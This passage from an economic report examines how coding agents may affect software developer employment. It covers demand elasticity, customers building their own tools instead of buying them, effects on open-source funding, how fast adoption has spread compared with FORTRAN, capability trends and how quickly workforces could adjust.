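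The result also depends on what agents cost. At an elasticity of 1.5, employment rises only if agents cost less than a third of what people do for the same work. Otherwise the price falls too little to bring in enough new orders to replace the work handed to agents. In the Bun port, agents cost about 37% of what people on average pay would have cost for the same work. The figure would be much lower if Bun's engineers earn far more than average. In this model, cheaper agents are better for employment as long as people keep some of the work. If agents cost 1% of what people do instead of 5%, employment would be 3.6 times its original level when agents did 99% of the work. However, buyers would have to want about 356 times as much software, and no evidence supports a constant elasticity over such a range.

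Nobody has measured f for software as a whole. If coding took 30% of a developer's time and agents did all the coding and nothing else, f would be 0.3 and employment would rise by about 16%. In the Bun port, f was about 0.99.

### Customers who build their own software

A company that needs a tool has usually had to buy one or pay a programmer to build it. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, ask whether coding agents are changing that choice. Buying involves a subscription, connecting the product to other systems, administration and the difficulty of leaving later. Building involves writing and checking the software, moving the company's data, hosting, maintenance and the risk of failure. Agents clearly lower the cost of writing the software, but whether they lower the other costs of building much is an open question.

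Maintenance may decide whether it is better to build software or buy it, as an invented example shows. A department pays $15 a month for each of 50 people to use a screen recorder, or $27,000 over three years. A developer would need six weeks to write a replacement and two weeks a year to maintain it, which comes to about $34,000 at average pay. With agents, writing it takes half a week and $500 in model charges, so the total falls to about $19,000 and building becomes cheaper. But if maintenance takes three weeks a year, the total is about $27,600, and the department should keep its subscription.

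Surveys suggest that some companies have begun to build software instead of buying it. Malo and colleagues cite a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026. In that survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had passed up at least one program or feature it might have bought, because its own staff could make an equivalent with coding agents. The figure does not measure the money involved, since a firm that skipped one small add-on counts the same as one that dropped a major system. In a 2026 survey by the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, only 18.6% of the 13,338 respondents who built software for their own organisations said they were replacing paid products. Far more were writing small scripts or internal tools for their team.

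National spending figures show no shift toward in-house software yet. Software that US firms made for themselves fell from 14.0% of software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while packaged software rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. But the government values in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so the figure doesn't change if an accountant builds a tool with an AI agent or the same developers build twice as much. In August 2026, employment at software publishers was 1.7% below its 2022 peak, which also gives little sign that customers are leaving.

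AI tools can already produce software that looks like a commercial product. On a benchmark in which agents build web applications from short specifications, recent models passed 86% to 92% of the functional tests on average, in an environment that did some of the usual setup for them. Malo and colleagues also examined the Craft suite, an open-source project to copy Photoshop, Word, Excel and nine other applications. It reached 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days, with AI credited on at least 61% of the recorded changes. The project's own plans rated the typical application about 50% ready for real work, without the remaining work that customers pay vendors for.

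Small programming jobs look more exposed to AI. In its latest reported quarter, the freelance marketplace Fiverr had 21.9% fewer active buyers and 15.5% less marketplace revenue than a year earlier, and its managers partly blamed AI. Fiverr's freelancers do many things besides programming, so this is weak evidence about programmers. But it fits the case of the small wholesaler, who may not need a programmer if an AI agent can write the stock-control program.

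If customers do leave vendors, the total time people spend on software could rise while the number of programmers falls, because each customer would repeat work that a vendor does once for all of them. Suppose a vendor employs 20 developers and sells one product to 5,000 companies, and each company replaces it with its own tool, which takes an employee one week a year to maintain. The 20 developers would lose their jobs, but the companies together would spend more than 100 working years annually on their tools, about five times as much as the developers did.

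Customers who have agents write their programs may also weaken the supply of free software that the agents use. In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) model a market in which the people who maintain open-source packages earn their living from users who visit their websites, report bugs and buy related services. Agents use the packages without doing any of that. If only professional developers use AI to write software, the model predicts more and better open-source packages, because they become cheaper to make. If end users also rely on agents, it predicts fewer. The maker of Tailwind, a popular package for designing web pages, reported that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although more people were using Tailwind than ever. One company's experience doesn't prove the model, but it shows how the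 income that pays programmers can fall even as use of their software rises.

### The speed of change

At first, AI tools spread no faster than FORTRAN had. FORTRAN was producing more than half of the instructions for IBM's 704 computers within about 18 months of its release. Koren and colleagues cite an estimate that by the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, AI was writing 29% to 30% of the Python functions from American contributors to GitHub. But FORTRAN's first users worked at about 66 computers, while AI tools reached an occupation of well over a million people. Use of AI tools has grown quickly since then. Malo and colleagues counted 16.5 million public code changes credited to an AI tool in September 2026, about 20 times as many as a year earlier. The count is rough, because crediting is optional and some changes may be counted twice.

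Koren and colleagues report that early adoption of AI coding tools was associated with only a 3.6% rise in code contributions in the 2024 data.

The earlier tools mostly reduced programmers' work once. FORTRAN cut the work of coding and debugging to perhaps a fifth of what it had been, and later versions did not repeat that reduction every year. The languages in the table arrived over more than two decades, which gave employers and schools time to adjust to each. AI tools have kept improving. The research group METR measures how long a skilled person would take to do the programming tasks that a model completes half of the time. That time was four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 17 hours for a model released in April 2026, slightly beyond the range that METR can measure reliably. Malo and colleagues calculate that it has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, a sevenfold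 increase each year.

The measure covers only benchmark tasks with clear results, and a 50% success rate is far too low for unsupervised work. At an 80% success rate, the same model's limit was about three hours. METR has also stopped updating the series, so it does not cover models released since April. Prices have also fallen. On one coding benchmark, the cheapest run that solved at least 60% of the problems cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 eight months later.

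Companies change more slowly than the tools do. Narayanan and Kapoor quote an analyst at the research firm Forrester who asks companies planning AI layoffs whether they have a tested AI application ready to do the jobs. Nine times out of ten, the analyst says, they have not started on one. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a company that dismisses staff loses the knowledge needed to use agents well, which gives employers a reason to shrink by not replacing people who leave.

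How far employers can cut developers without layoffs depends on how fast the change happens. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections imply that about 78,000 software developers a year, a little under 5% of the total, change occupation or stop working. Employers could therefore cut their developers by up to that much each year without dismissing anyone, although beginners would find hardly any openings. In the worked example, human employment falls by 58% as the share of work done by agents rises from 95% to 99%. At the projected rate, departures alone would take about 18 years to cut employment that much. If agents made the same advance in two or three years, most of the fall would have to come from layoffs.
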